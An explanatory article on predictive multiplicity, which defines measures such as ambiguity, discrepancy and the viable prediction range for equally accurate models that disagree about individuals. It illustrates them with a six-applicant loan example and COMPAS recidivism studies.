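# Measures of predictive multiplicity and their estimation from sampled models

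## Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for the same person. A bank forecasting loan defaults can usually build many models with the same overall accuracy, and one may classify an applicant as a likely defaulter while another classifies the same applicant as safe. Because the bank will use only one model, whether the applicant gets the loan depends partly on which one it happened to build, and the model's accuracy figures don't show this. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several measures of how common such conflicts are and how large they get. The measures differ in what they count, and for most kinds of model nobody can compute them exactly because there are too many qualifying models to list.

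### Scores, decisions and errors

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of a fixed list of classes. For a lender, the case is an applicant, described by features such as income, existing debt and payment history, and the classes are "will default" and "will repay". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the rule until its outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible.

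Most classifiers first produce a score, the probability that the model assigns to an outcome for one person, and then use a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses the common convention in which f(x) is the estimated probability that person x belongs to the positive class (here, the defaulters), and the decision is 1 if f(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the decision is usually the class with the highest score.

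An error is a decision that does not match what the person went on to do. The error rate is the share of decisions in a dataset that are errors, and accuracy is the share that are correct. Loss is a more general measure of how badly a prediction misses the outcome, and models are trained to make it small on average. The error rate is a crude average loss in which each person counts as 0 or 1. Log loss is a finer measure, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a person repays, a default score of .55 gives a log loss of about 0.80 and a score of .99 gives about 4.6, while the error rate counts each as one error.

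### How several models come to be equally good

If a model makes errors, the same number of errors could in principle have fallen on other people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert et al., 2026) gives this as the basic reason why equally good models exist. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) illustrates it with a toy dataset of 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The points are all positive at two opposite corners and all negative at the other two. A linear classifier draws a straight line and labels everything on one side of it positive, so on this dataset it can get at most three corners right. There are four ways to do that. Each of the four resulting classifiers has an error rate of 25%, and any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points. New data of the same kind would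 not help choose between them, because all four would do equally well on it.

The alternative models come from the developer's ordinary choices about which features to include, which past cases to train on, what type of model to use and which random seed to start training from. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes each choice as a fork, where another option might have led to a model of similar accuracy.

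Statisticians had noted in passing since at least the 1980s that different models can fit the same data about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) named this the "Rashomon Effect", after the Kurosawa film in which four people testify about the same incident and tell very different stories. His main example was linear regression. If an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible subsets. Generally, many of them give errors within 1% of the lowest, but each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

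Breiman was concerned with explanation, because an analyst cannot infer how nature works from any one equation if many fit equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shared that concern and studied the effect itself. They called the collection of near-optimal models a Rashomon set and computed the most and the least that its members could rely on a given variable. Marx and colleagues shifted the question from explanations to the people affected by the predictions. They defined predictive multiplicity and proposed the first two measures of it, both for yes-or-no decisions. On a public dataset about re-arrest, the decisions for 44% of individuals changed under at least one linear model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Measures for scores followed in 2022. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed the field in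 *Systemizing Multiplicity* and found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme, about a third of them on conflicting predictions.

### The Rashomon set

Every measure starts from a decision about which models count as equally good. In symbols, the Rashomon set is

S = {h ∈ H : M(h) ≤ M(h₀) + ε}

or, in words, all models h in the class H whose performance M is at most ε worse than that of the baseline h₀. Marx and colleagues call S the ε-level set and its members competing models.

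The hypothesis class H contains all the models under consideration, for example every linear classifier on the given features. If the baseline stays fixed, enlarging H can add competing models but cannot remove any.

M is the performance metric, written so that lower is better. It may be the error rate, log loss or another metric, and the choice can affect which models are in the set. M also depends implicitly on the dataset used to compute it, as Dong and Rudin (2019) point out in *Variable Importance Clouds*. Marx and colleagues use the training data and Frohnapfel and colleagues use a separate test set, so the same model could qualify under one convention and fail under the other. A developer may also impose several metrics at once, and Ganesh and colleagues generalise the definition to allow this, with a separate tolerance for each metric.

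The baseline h₀ is the model that would be deployed, normally the one with the lowest loss. For their linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues searched for the lowest attainable training error so that no conflict could be blamed on a poor baseline. Fisher and colleagues allow any reference model, including a flowchart that a hospital already uses to judge the severity of injuries. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses no baseline and defines the set as all models with loss of at most ε. There ε is an absolute limit on the loss, whereas in the formula above it is a margin above the baseline, so a value of ε from one definition cannot be used in the other.

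The last ingredient, the error tolerance ε, is how far a model's error can exceed the baseline's while the model still counts as competing. It can be zero (the four lines through the square tie exactly), but Marx and colleagues argue for a positive value because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may be better in use. How large to make ε is a separate problem, and the choice changes every number that follows.

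Membership in S depends only on performance, so two models in S may work quite differently inside and still make the same predictions for everyone in the data. Black and colleagues call a difference in internal workings procedural multiplicity. They cite a pair of credit models that make identical predictions on every point, although one bases its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Models that make different predictions must also differ in their internal workings.

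Similarly accurate models can differ substantially and still agree on most individual predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate scoring systems to predict which people released from Catalan prisons would return. The feature weights varied substantially between systems, but two systems drawn at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, mainly because their errors fell largely on the same people. Some of this agreement may come from how the systems were selected. Each also had to meet fairness and consistency requirements, and the 78 are only a sample found by a search, so the full Rashomon set may contain more disagreement.

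### Six applicants and four models

In an example small enough to compute by hand, six people, A to F, apply for a loan. A, B and C will default; D, E and F will repay. Four models estimate each applicant's risk of default, and a score of 0.5 or more leads to the decision "default". H contains just these four models, the metric is the error rate, and the baseline is g0.

| Applicant | Outcome | g0 (baseline) | g1 | g2 | g3 |
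|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | .90 | .85 | .90 | .80 |
| B | default | .70 | .60 | .40 | .75 |
| C | default | .45 | .55 | .40 | .48 |
| D | repay | .55 | .60 | .45 | .52 |
| E | repay | .30 | .55 | .35 | .12 |
| F | repay | .10 | .10 | .10 | .05 |
| Wrong decisions | | C, D | D, E | B, C | C, D |

The baseline misses C, who defaults but scores below the threshold, and wrongly flags D. Model g1 correctly flags C but wrongly flags D and E. Model g2 flags no one who repays but misses B and C. Model g3 makes the same two mistakes as the baseline. Each model is wrong about two of the six people, an error rate of one third, so all four belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0.

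The models tie only because the metric is the error rate. g3 has the lowest average log loss at 0.36, followed by g0 at 0.42, g2 at 0.51 and g1 at 0.52. If average log loss were the metric and the baseline stayed the same, g1 and g2 would be excluded at ε = 0, and no conflicting decisions would remain in the table.

Measures based on scores can also disagree with measures based on decisions, so neither kind can replace the other. Models g0 and g3 agree on all six decisions, but E's risk is 30% under one and 12% under the other. If the lender sets interest rates by risk, that difference matters to E. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, illustrate the same effect with two models of nearly equal performance that make identical yes-or-no predictions, although one puts a certain individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.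 The reverse happens with applicant C, whom models g3 and g1 score at .48 and .55, only seven points apart but on opposite sides of the threshold. Hsu and Calmon object to measures based on decisions for this reason, since scores of .49 and .51 are almost the same estimate but a threshold between them produces opposite decisions.

### Maxima and averages, persons and datasets

The baseline, g2 and g3 all clear C; only g1 does not. One way to describe C's situation is by whether any competing model reverses the baseline's decision. Here g1 does, and adding more models to the set would not change that. A measure like this, which takes a maximum over the Rashomon set, is a worst-case measure. Adding models cannot lower it as long as the baseline stays fixed.

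The alternative is to measure how the models divide. Frohnapfel and colleagues use a conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side, which runs from 0 to 0.5. For C it is 1/4. A fifth model that sided with the baseline would lower it to 1/5, and one that sided with g1 would raise it to 2/5. Because this is an average-case measure, it can rise or fall as the set grows. Unlike a maximum, it also requires a weight for each model. Equal weights seem natural for four models in a table. When the models come from repeated training runs, each model's weight is the probability that the training procedure produces it, so a different procedure could give a different average over the same Rashomon set.

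Hsu and Calmon require every measure to behave as worst-case measures do: if one set of scores contains another, the measure for the larger set must be at least as high. That would disqualify averages, which seems too strict, because averages and worst-case measures describe different things and a reader may well want both. In the Catalan study, randomly drawn pairs of models agreed 91% of the time, so the average disagreement was 9%. But the 78 systems were unanimous for only about 70% of people, so for roughly three in ten at least one system differed from the rest. The 9% alone would make the problem look rare, but most of the models usually agreed even about those three in ten, which the 30% alone would not show.

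The measures also differ in whether they describe one person or a whole dataset.

| Measure | What it records | Maximum or average | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | share of people whose prediction some competing model changes | maximum | dataset |
| Discrepancy | largest share of people whose predictions a single competing model changes | maximum | dataset |
| Viable prediction range | lowest and highest score among competing models | maximum | person |
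| Score variance | spread of scores around their mean | average | person |
| Pairwise disagreement | chance that two random models give different decisions | average | person |
| Rashomon capacity | spread of scores in information-theoretic terms | maximum | person |

Figures for each person can always be turned into one for the dataset, by averaging them or by counting the people above some level, but the dataset figure can't be turned back into personal ones. A developer can see from an ambiguity of 44% that model choice matters a great deal for the population, but an applicant can't tell from it whether they are among the 44%. Frohnapfel and colleagues regard the personal figure as the one with legal weight in Europe, since the EU's AI Act includes accuracy "for specific persons" in the documentation it requires for high-risk systems.

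## Ambiguity and discrepancy in yes-or-no decisions

Ambiguity and discrepancy both count the decisions that change when a competing model replaces the baseline. Marx and colleagues defined them for classifiers with two classes. Let n be the number of people, S the Rashomon set and h(xᵢ) the decision of model h about person i. Then

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h∈S} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_{h∈S} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

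where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The two formulas have the same parts in a different order. To compute ambiguity, one checks for each person whether any competing model reverses the baseline's decision, then takes the share of people for whom at least one does. The reversals can come from a different model for each person. To compute discrepancy, one works out the share of people whose decisions each model reverses, then takes the largest share, so all the reversals counted come from the same model.

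In the table below, a 1 marks each decision about the six loan applicants that differs from the baseline's.

| Applicant | g1 | g2 | g3 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 | 4/6 |

Ambiguity is 4/6, the share in the last column. Discrepancy is 2/6, the largest share in the columns for g1, g2 and g3. Discrepancy can't exceed ambiguity, because everyone whose decision changes under the model that changes the most decisions is also counted in ambiguity. Ambiguity can't exceed discrepancy multiplied by the number of alternative models, because the share of decisions each alternative reverses is at most the discrepancy. This second limit is too loose to be useful when there are many models.

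Neither formula uses the outcomes (who actually defaulted), which matter only for deciding which models belong to S. A reversed decision therefore counts the same whether it corrects a baseline mistake or introduces a new one. Model g1, for example, corrects the baseline's mistake about C and introduces a new one about E.

### How the error rate limits discrepancy

When two yes-or-no models give a person different decisions, exactly one of them is wrong. So the people on whom h and h₀ disagree are those whom one model gets wrong and the other gets right. If R is the error rate, the share of such people is

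R(h₀) + R(h) − 2 × (share of people both models get wrong)

The last term can only lower the total, and a competing model has R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε. It follows that

discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε

Marx and colleagues prove the same bound with the triangle inequality, treating the outcomes and the two sets of predictions as three points in space. The bound also holds with more than two classes, because two models that disagree may both be wrong but can't both be right. The errors and disagreements must be measured on the same data. If a model qualifies on the training data but disagreements are measured on a separate test set, its test error may be more than ε above the baseline's.

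For the six applicants, the bound is 2 × 2/6, or 4/6, twice the actual discrepancy. The discrepancy is smaller because the competing models share mistakes with the baseline. The baseline and g1 are both wrong about D, and each is wrong about one other person, so they disagree on only those two people. The same happens with g2, which shares the baseline's mistake about C. To reach the bound, a competing model must have the highest error rate the tolerance allows and share none of the baseline's mistakes.

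The four-corner dataset described earlier meets both conditions. Its four best linear classifiers each have an error rate of 25% and get a different corner wrong. Any two of them therefore disagree at two corners, the one that each gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%, exactly twice the error rate. Ambiguity is 100% because, whichever classifier is the baseline, the other three between them disagree with it at all four corners.

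Ambiguity has no comparable ceiling. Suppose the hypothesis class is flexible enough to contain, for each of 1,000 people, a model that is wrong only about that person. All 1,000 models have an error rate of 0.1%, so they tie. With any one of them as the baseline, discrepancy is 0.2% and ambiguity is 100%. Ambiguity can therefore be very high even when every competing model is almost perfect, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how flexible the class is.

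Marx and colleagues conclude from the bound that a less accurate baseline leaves more room for multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of diagnostic models in medicine, similarly describes error as the "space" in which disagreement can occur. But if the models all make the same mistakes, discrepancy is zero however high the error rate.

### Who could contest a decision, and how much one replacement could change

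Marx and colleagues give the two measures different uses. Ambiguity counts the people whose decisions depend on which model the developer chose, and they argue that these people should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result. Discrepancy is for someone who is about to replace a model and wants to know how many decisions could change at once. The lender's decisions on four applicants depend on the model, but any single replacement would change at most two of them.

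Ambiguity somewhat overstates how many people have a reason to complain. Of the four ambiguous applicants, the baseline refuses B and D, who could both point out that g2 would have approved them. The baseline approves C and E, whom g1 would refuse, so they benefited from the choice of baseline. To find how many refusals are open to challenge, a lender should count only reversals from refusal to approval, which here gives 2/6.

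One response to such challenges is to grant them in advance. Marx and colleagues suggest considering the favourable prediction for people who receive conflicting ones, and Singh and Castillo tested a rule of this kind on their Catalan prison data. It gives each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems assigns, so one favourable system is enough for a prediction of no return to prison. The rule had better balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on people who returned and on people who did not) than combining the systems or picking one at random for each person. However, it misses more of the people who do return, which makes it worse for public safety. For the lender, the same rule would approve everyone except A, correcting the mistake about D but adding one about B, who defaults.

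Frohnapfel and colleagues object that ambiguity treats a person with one dissenting model the same as a person on whom the models split evenly. They propose counting only people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level. At level zero, this count equals ordinary ambiguity. In the loan example, B, C, D and E each have a conflict ratio of 1/4, so the count falls from four people to none at any level of 1/4 or higher. The adjusted count is more informative about how serious the conflicts are but, like the conflict ratio, it can fall as the set of models grows.

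### Eight recidivism datasets

To find out how large the measures are in practice, Marx and colleagues built eight datasets from three US sources. Two came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Two covered felony defendants in large urban counties, and the other four covered prisoners released in 1994. Depending on the dataset, the outcome was re-arrest for any offence, re-arrest for a violent crime or a drug offence, or failure to appear in court. The datasets ranged from 5,380 to 114,522 people, with 18 to 22 features for each person.

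The researchers added copies of cases with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, and found that this had a negligible effect on the measures. They used 80% of each dataset to fit the linear classifier with the lowest error rate they could find, and kept the rest for testing. They computed the measures with integer programs, which search over all linear classifiers instead of a sample.

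The baselines were wrong about 31% to 38% of people in the training data and had similar error rates on the test data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound therefore allows a discrepancy of at least 63%, so it rules out very little. Measured ambiguity at that tolerance varied widely across the eight datasets, from 4% to 53%. In the dataset with 4% ambiguity, hardly any decisions depended on the choice between good linear models, even though the baseline was wrong about at least 31% of people in the training data.

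On the COMPAS data for re-arrest of any kind, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Two alternative models could have reversed at most 34% of decisions between them, so at least three must have contributed to the 44%. The competing model that differed most from the baseline had a training error of 33.6%, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. Together with the discrepancy, these error rates imply that both models were wrong on roughly 25% of the training cases, so the competing model shared about three quarters of the baseline's mistakes. The two models also disagreed on 15% of people in the test data.

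A person can be ambiguous because of a competing model that makes almost the same decisions as the baseline. For one person whom the baseline predicted would be re-arrested, Marx and colleagues found a competing model that predicted the opposite, changed hardly any other predictions, and had the same error rate to one decimal place. The two models had quite different weights, however. Being 25 or younger added 10.3 points to the competing model's score and only 0.5 to the baseline's.

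The paper also considers whether a second criterion could settle which model to use. Among the models within the one-point tolerance, the researchers looked for those whose accuracy was most similar for African Americans and other groups. With a 1% tolerance on this criterion too, 102 models remained.

Ambiguity also differed between groups. On the COMPAS data for violent re-arrest, 72.9% of African Americans had a decision that some competing model reversed, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians, 32.5% of Hispanics and 34.4% of everyone else. African Americans were therefore about twice as likely as Caucasians to have a prediction that depended on the developer's choice of model. The average across the four groups, weighted by size, is 53%, the top of the range for the eight datasets.

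That gap in COMPAS data can vary with the type of model and the measure. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on resampled versions of a COMPAS dataset and measured how often two of the forests agreed about the same person. Agreement was practically the same across racial groups, although the forests disagreed a great deal overall and split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of people. This result is compatible with the gap because an exhaustive search for any linear model that reverses a decision can find conflicts that rarely occur between models from ordinary training. A claim about unequal ambiguity should therefore name the type of model and the measure as well as the dataset.

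More recent studies have also found high ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues report an ambiguity of 52% on a version of the COMPAS data, over a Rashomon set of more than two million small decision trees. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares sources of randomness in training, such as the order of the training cases, and reports values up to about 50%. In that study, a training setup that produced more competing models did not necessarily have higher ambiguity. Adding models to a collection cannot lower its ambiguity, but here the larger collection did not contain the smaller one. Ambiguity also levelled off at moderate values of ε, after which further models mostly disagreed with the baseline about people who were already ambiguous.

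### Scores close to the threshold

The main objection to both measures, raised by Hsu and Calmon, is that a change in score from .49 to .51 counts as a full conflict, just like a change from .05 to .95. They add that moving the threshold can create conflicts even with a single model, because some decisions change although the scores do not.

In the loan example, the choice of threshold determines whether there is any ambiguity. Suppose the scores stay the same but the lender refuses applicants at .58 instead of .50. The baseline and g3 now approve D and are wrong only about C, while g1 and g2 are each still wrong about two people. At ε = 0, the Rashomon set shrinks to the baseline and g3, which agree on every decision, so ambiguity falls from 4/6 to zero. At ε = 1/6, all four models qualify again, but ambiguity is 2/6 and discrepancy is 1/6, half their original values.

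Some evidence suggests that the objection matters in practice. Singh and Castillo found that the disagreements among their 78 systems were concentrated on people whose scores were, on average, close to the threshold. In such a dataset, many of the conflicts that count toward ambiguity will involve people whom every model scores close to the threshold.

Small differences in score matter because people are subject to decisions. If the cutoff for a loan is .50, an applicant at .51 is approved and one at .49 is refused. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied models trained with random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. They ask, from the applicant's side, why a model should refuse someone a loan if other models with indistinguishable accuracy would have approved it. Close scores may make the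 refusal harder to justify, since a trivial difference between models was enough to cause it.

This reply is convincing where a threshold determines what happens to people. It is weaker where the score itself has consequences, as with E's interest rate, because a large change in score is not counted unless it crosses the threshold. Hsu and Calmon themselves recommend reporting multiplicity for both scores and decisions. Versions of ambiguity and discrepancy for scores count only changes above a stated size, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that the right size depends on the application and might be 5% or 30%.

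### The choice of baseline

Both measures also depend on the baseline, because the tolerance is measured from its error rate. If a lender deploys a model that is one percentage point worse than the best available, a tolerance of one point admits models up to two points worse than the best. The Rashomon set and the ambiguity are then at least as large as they would be with the best model as the baseline. Marx and colleagues use the most accurate baseline they can find, but the definition in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, which follows a 2025 paper by Hamman and colleagues, requires only a reference model with satisfactory performance. Two studies with different baselines could therefore report different values even if they used the same data, hypothesis class and ε.

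For a fixed Rashomon set, ambiguity does not depend on which member is the baseline, because a person is ambiguous whenever any models in the set disagree about them. Discrepancy can depend on the baseline. All four of the lender's models tie, so the lender could just as reasonably have deployed g1. Models g1 and g2 share no mistakes and disagree about B, C, D and E. With g1 as the baseline, discrepancy is 4/6 instead of 2/6, while ambiguity stays at 4/6.

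Replacing the baseline with another model in the Rashomon set can at most double the discrepancy. If two models disagree about someone, at least one of them must also disagree with the original baseline about that person, so the two models disagree about at most twice the share of people given by the original discrepancy. For the COMPAS re-arrest data, the discrepancy is 17%, so no two models in the Rashomon set disagree about more than roughly 34% of people.

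## The viable prediction range of a risk score

Yes-or-no ambiguity and discrepancy leave out changes in score that do not cross the threshold, such as those that could alter E's interest rate. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore introduced the viable prediction range, the lowest and highest scores that competing models give one person:

V(xᵢ) = [min_{h∈S} h(xᵢ), max_{h∈S} h(xᵢ)]

Here h(xᵢ) is the score that model h gives person i, where the formulas for yes-or-no decisions used the decision. The six loan applicants have these ranges:

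| Applicant | Baseline score | Viable prediction range | Width | Largest change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .80 to .90 | .10 | .10 |
| B | .70 | .40 to .75 | .35 | .30 |
| C | .45 | .40 to .55 | .15 | .10 |
| D | .55 | .45 to .60 | .15 | .10 |
| E | .30 | .12 to .55 | .43 | .25 |
| F | .10 | .05 to .10 | .05 | .05 |

E has the widest range. A lender that prices loans by risk could charge E for a 12% or a 55% risk of default, depending on which of two models with the same error rate it used.

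The ranges also show whose decisions depend on which model is used. If the lower end is below the threshold of .50 and the upper end is at or above it, at least one model approves the applicant and at least one refuses. This is true of B, C, D and E, the four applicants already counted as ambiguous. Some later work keeps only the width of the range. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), for example, describes the measure as the largest possible difference between a person's scores. The width is enough to rank people by how much their scores vary, but a width of .15 could mean .40 to .55, as for C, or .05 to .20, where every model gives the same decision.

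Watson-Daniels and colleagues caution that competing models may not produce every score between the two ends of the range. In the example, no model scores B between .40 and .60. Such gaps are typical of a finite hypothesis class. They can't occur in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, if the metric is log loss. The weights that keep the loss within ε of the minimum form a convex set, so one can gradually change the weights from those of the model at one end of the range to those of the model at the other without leaving the Rashomon set. The score changes continuously along the way, so it passes through every value in between.

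### Why the range has no coverage probability

A viable prediction range looks like a confidence interval, but it has no stated probability of containing the person's true risk. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past cases to build a set of outcomes that will include the next person's outcome with a chosen probability, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For a viable prediction range, the developer chooses only ε, the amount of performance loss to tolerate. The competing models may agree closely on a person's score and all be wrong, perhaps because the data lack a feature that matters.

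Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, study a similar interval and measure its coverage separately. They keep every model whose relative likelihood is at least α. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it assigned to the observed outcomes, divided by the probability the best model assigned to them. They liken the resulting set of models to a confidence region and test its coverage on datasets that supply the true probabilities. In their illustration, an event with a true probability of .5 happens in six of ten trials, so the best estimate is .6. With α at .9, the interval runs from about .53 to .67 and misses the true value. The relative likelihood of .5 is about .82, so lowering α to .8 would widen the interval enough to include it.

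The two kinds of interval coincide when the metric is average log loss and the baseline is the best model in the class. A model is then within ε of the baseline exactly when its relative likelihood is at least e^(−nε), where n is the number of people in the data. With ε = .01, the cutoff is about .90 for ten people and .00005 for 1,000, so the same tolerance is strict by statistical standards in a tiny dataset and extremely loose in a large one. A confidence interval also narrows as data accumulate, but the viable prediction range need not, because a model that is truly .005 worse than the best stays within a tolerance of .01 however much data there is.

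Watson-Daniels and colleagues recommend choosing ε to reflect the uncertainty in the baseline's measured performance, which a developer can estimate by resampling the data. This gives a reason for the tolerance, but it still doesn't give the prediction range a coverage probability, because uncertainty about a model's average performance is different from uncertainty about one person's risk.

### Counting large changes in score

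To summarise a whole dataset, Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to scores. A competing model conflicts with the baseline about a person if their two scores differ by at least a deviation threshold, δ:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[max_{h∈S} |h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

discrepancy = max_{h∈S} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

Ambiguity is the share of people whose score changes by δ or more under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose scores change by that much under a single competing model. If a lender did not use the model for anyone with a conflicting score, ambiguity would be the share of applicants the lender had to assess another way.

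The ranges and the baseline scores are enough to calculate ambiguity. A person's largest change is the distance from the baseline score to the farther end of the range. B's baseline score of .70 is .30 above the lower end and .05 below the upper end, so the largest change is .30. At δ = .20, only B and E have a largest change of at least .20, so ambiguity is 2/6. The width of the range is not enough to determine who counts. E's range is wider than B's, but E's baseline score is nearer the middle of its range, so only B counts at δ = .30.

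Calculating discrepancy requires each model's scores, because the ranges don't record which model produced which score. At δ = .20, g1 changes only E's score enough to count, g2 changes only B's, and g3 changes nobody's, so discrepancy is 1/6.

C and D do not count at this δ, although their decisions depend on the model. Their baseline scores are each .05 from the decision threshold, so a small change is enough to cross it. The opposite happens in the earlier example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, where one model scores a person at 9.3% and another scores the same person at 40.0%. They constructed the example with 400 artificial points, 200 in each class, and two models with log losses of .41 and .42. Replacing one model with the other would change no decisions, but the person's scores differ by 30.7 percentage points, which would count as a conflict at δ = .30.

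The right δ depends on how people use the scores. Watson-Daniels (2024) gives two examples in *The Roads Not Taken*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work. The first is a court tool that sorts defendants by their risk of failing to appear, with cutoffs at 10%, 20% and 30%. Watson-Daniels suggests δ = .10, and a rise of ten points would move anyone below 30% up at least one category. The second is stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, where the advice changes from no blood thinner to a possible prescription at 0.3%, and to a definite one at 2.9%. A δ of .10 would miss nearly every change that matters, so Watson-Daniels suggests .01.

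Even a well-chosen δ introduces its own cutoff. Model g3 lowers E's score by .18, which is a conflict at δ = .15 but not at .20. Among the six applicants, reducing δ from .20 to .10 raises ambiguity from 2/6 to 5/6 and discrepancy from 1/6 to 3/6. Watson-Daniels therefore recommends reporting the measures for several values of δ. Frohnapfel and colleagues use δ for the share of models that must give a conflicting prediction, so their "δ-ambiguity" is a different measure.

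The error rate limits discrepancy between yes-or-no decisions but not between scores. Suppose one model scores every defaulter at .95 and everyone else at .05, while another scores them at .60 and .40. Neither makes any errors at a threshold of .50, yet their scores differ by .35 for every person, so discrepancy at δ = .20 is 100%. The error rate is therefore a poor metric for selecting models when their scores matter. In the loan example, using log loss with g0 as the baseline and ε = 0 leaves only g0 and g3 in the Rashomon set. E's range shrinks to .12–.30 and B's to .70–.75, and ambiguity at δ = .20 falls to zero.

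Unlike ambiguity for decisions, ambiguity for scores can change with the baseline even if the Rashomon set stays the same. If all four models qualify and the lender deploys g3 instead of g0, the ranges stay the same, but E's largest change rises from .25 to .43, and ambiguity at δ = .30 rises from 1/6 to 2/6.

### Who has the widest ranges

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used artificial data to study which people are most likely to receive conflicting scores. They set δ at 20% and ε at 5%, and changed one property of the data at a time. When they spread the points out so that the two classes overlapped more, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21%. The ambiguous points tended to be outliers or to lie close to the boundary between the predicted classes.

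In a second experiment, Watson-Daniels and colleagues report an ambiguity of 1% when outliers are far from the decision boundary and 3% when they are near it. The difference is small, but the shape of the logistic curve helps explain it. Adding 1 to the weighted sum of features raises a score of .50 to .73, but a score of .99 only to .996. For someone with unusual features, small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the sum, which affects the score most when the person is near the boundary.

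The third experiment used two groups whose features predicted the outcome in different ways, so a linear model had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other. With ten majority points for each minority point, ambiguity was 7% overall but substantially higher in the minority. When the groups were equal in size, overall ambiguity rose to 53%, probably because a near-optimal model has to fit a large majority well but can favour either of two equal groups.

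The findings about people near the boundary and people with unusual features also hold in a real dataset, a US census sample used to predict who earns more than $50,000. With log loss as the metric, ε = .005 and δ = .20, Watson-Daniels reports that 49% of people were ambiguous. The share was 100% among those with baseline scores between 45% and 55%, and 16% among those below 10%. It was 66% among people whose features nobody else in the data shared, and less than 1% among those with more than 20 duplicates. At ε = .05, the tolerance used in the artificial experiments, everyone in the census sample was ambiguous. The artificial results are therefore better evidence of who is likely to be affected than of how many people are.

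Ambiguity also differed greatly between ethnic groups. For the risk of re-arrest, at ε = 1% and δ = 20%, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. Nearly every Hispanic person in the data could have received a score at least 20 percentage points higher or lower from a model that performed almost as well. Of these three groups, the smaller ones in the COMPAS data had higher ambiguity, as expected from the experiment with unequal groups. But group size may not be the cause, since the groups could also differ in how unusual their members' features are or how close their scores are to 50%.

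Marx and colleagues found the reverse order for yes-or-no ambiguity on violent re-arrest, with African Americans highest and Hispanics lowest. They predicted a different outcome, selected models by error rate and counted reversed decisions, so the results don't contradict each other. But neither result supports a general claim about which group predictive multiplicity affects most.

### Ranges that depend on two unusual models

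The main objection to the viable prediction range is that it depends on only two models, however unusual they are. Suppose the lender had 1,000 competing models, of which 998 scored E between .28 and .32, one gave .12 and one gave .55. E's range would still be .12 to .55, as it is with four models, even though nearly all the models now agree. The same objection applies to Rashomon capacity when there are two classes, because it then depends only on the two ends of the range.

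The usual reply is that the developer could have deployed any of the competing models. Frohnapfel and colleagues make this point on behalf of people about whom the models disagree, and Singh and Castillo call each of their 78 systems a plausible candidate for deployment because they had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. If the lender charges E for a risk of 55%, it is little comfort to E that most of the other models would have given a lower figure, and the lender still has to explain why it chose the model it did.

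The strength of the reply depends on where the extreme models came from. Singh and Castillo's systems came from a search for fair and accurate models, and the prison service could reasonably have adopted any of them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues instead find the ends of a range by training models to push one person's score up or down while losing as little performance as possible. A developer with no interest in that person might never produce such a model. The range is a good measure of how much freedom a developer has, including the freedom to favour or harm someone deliberately, but a poor guide to the scores that ordinary training is likely to produce.

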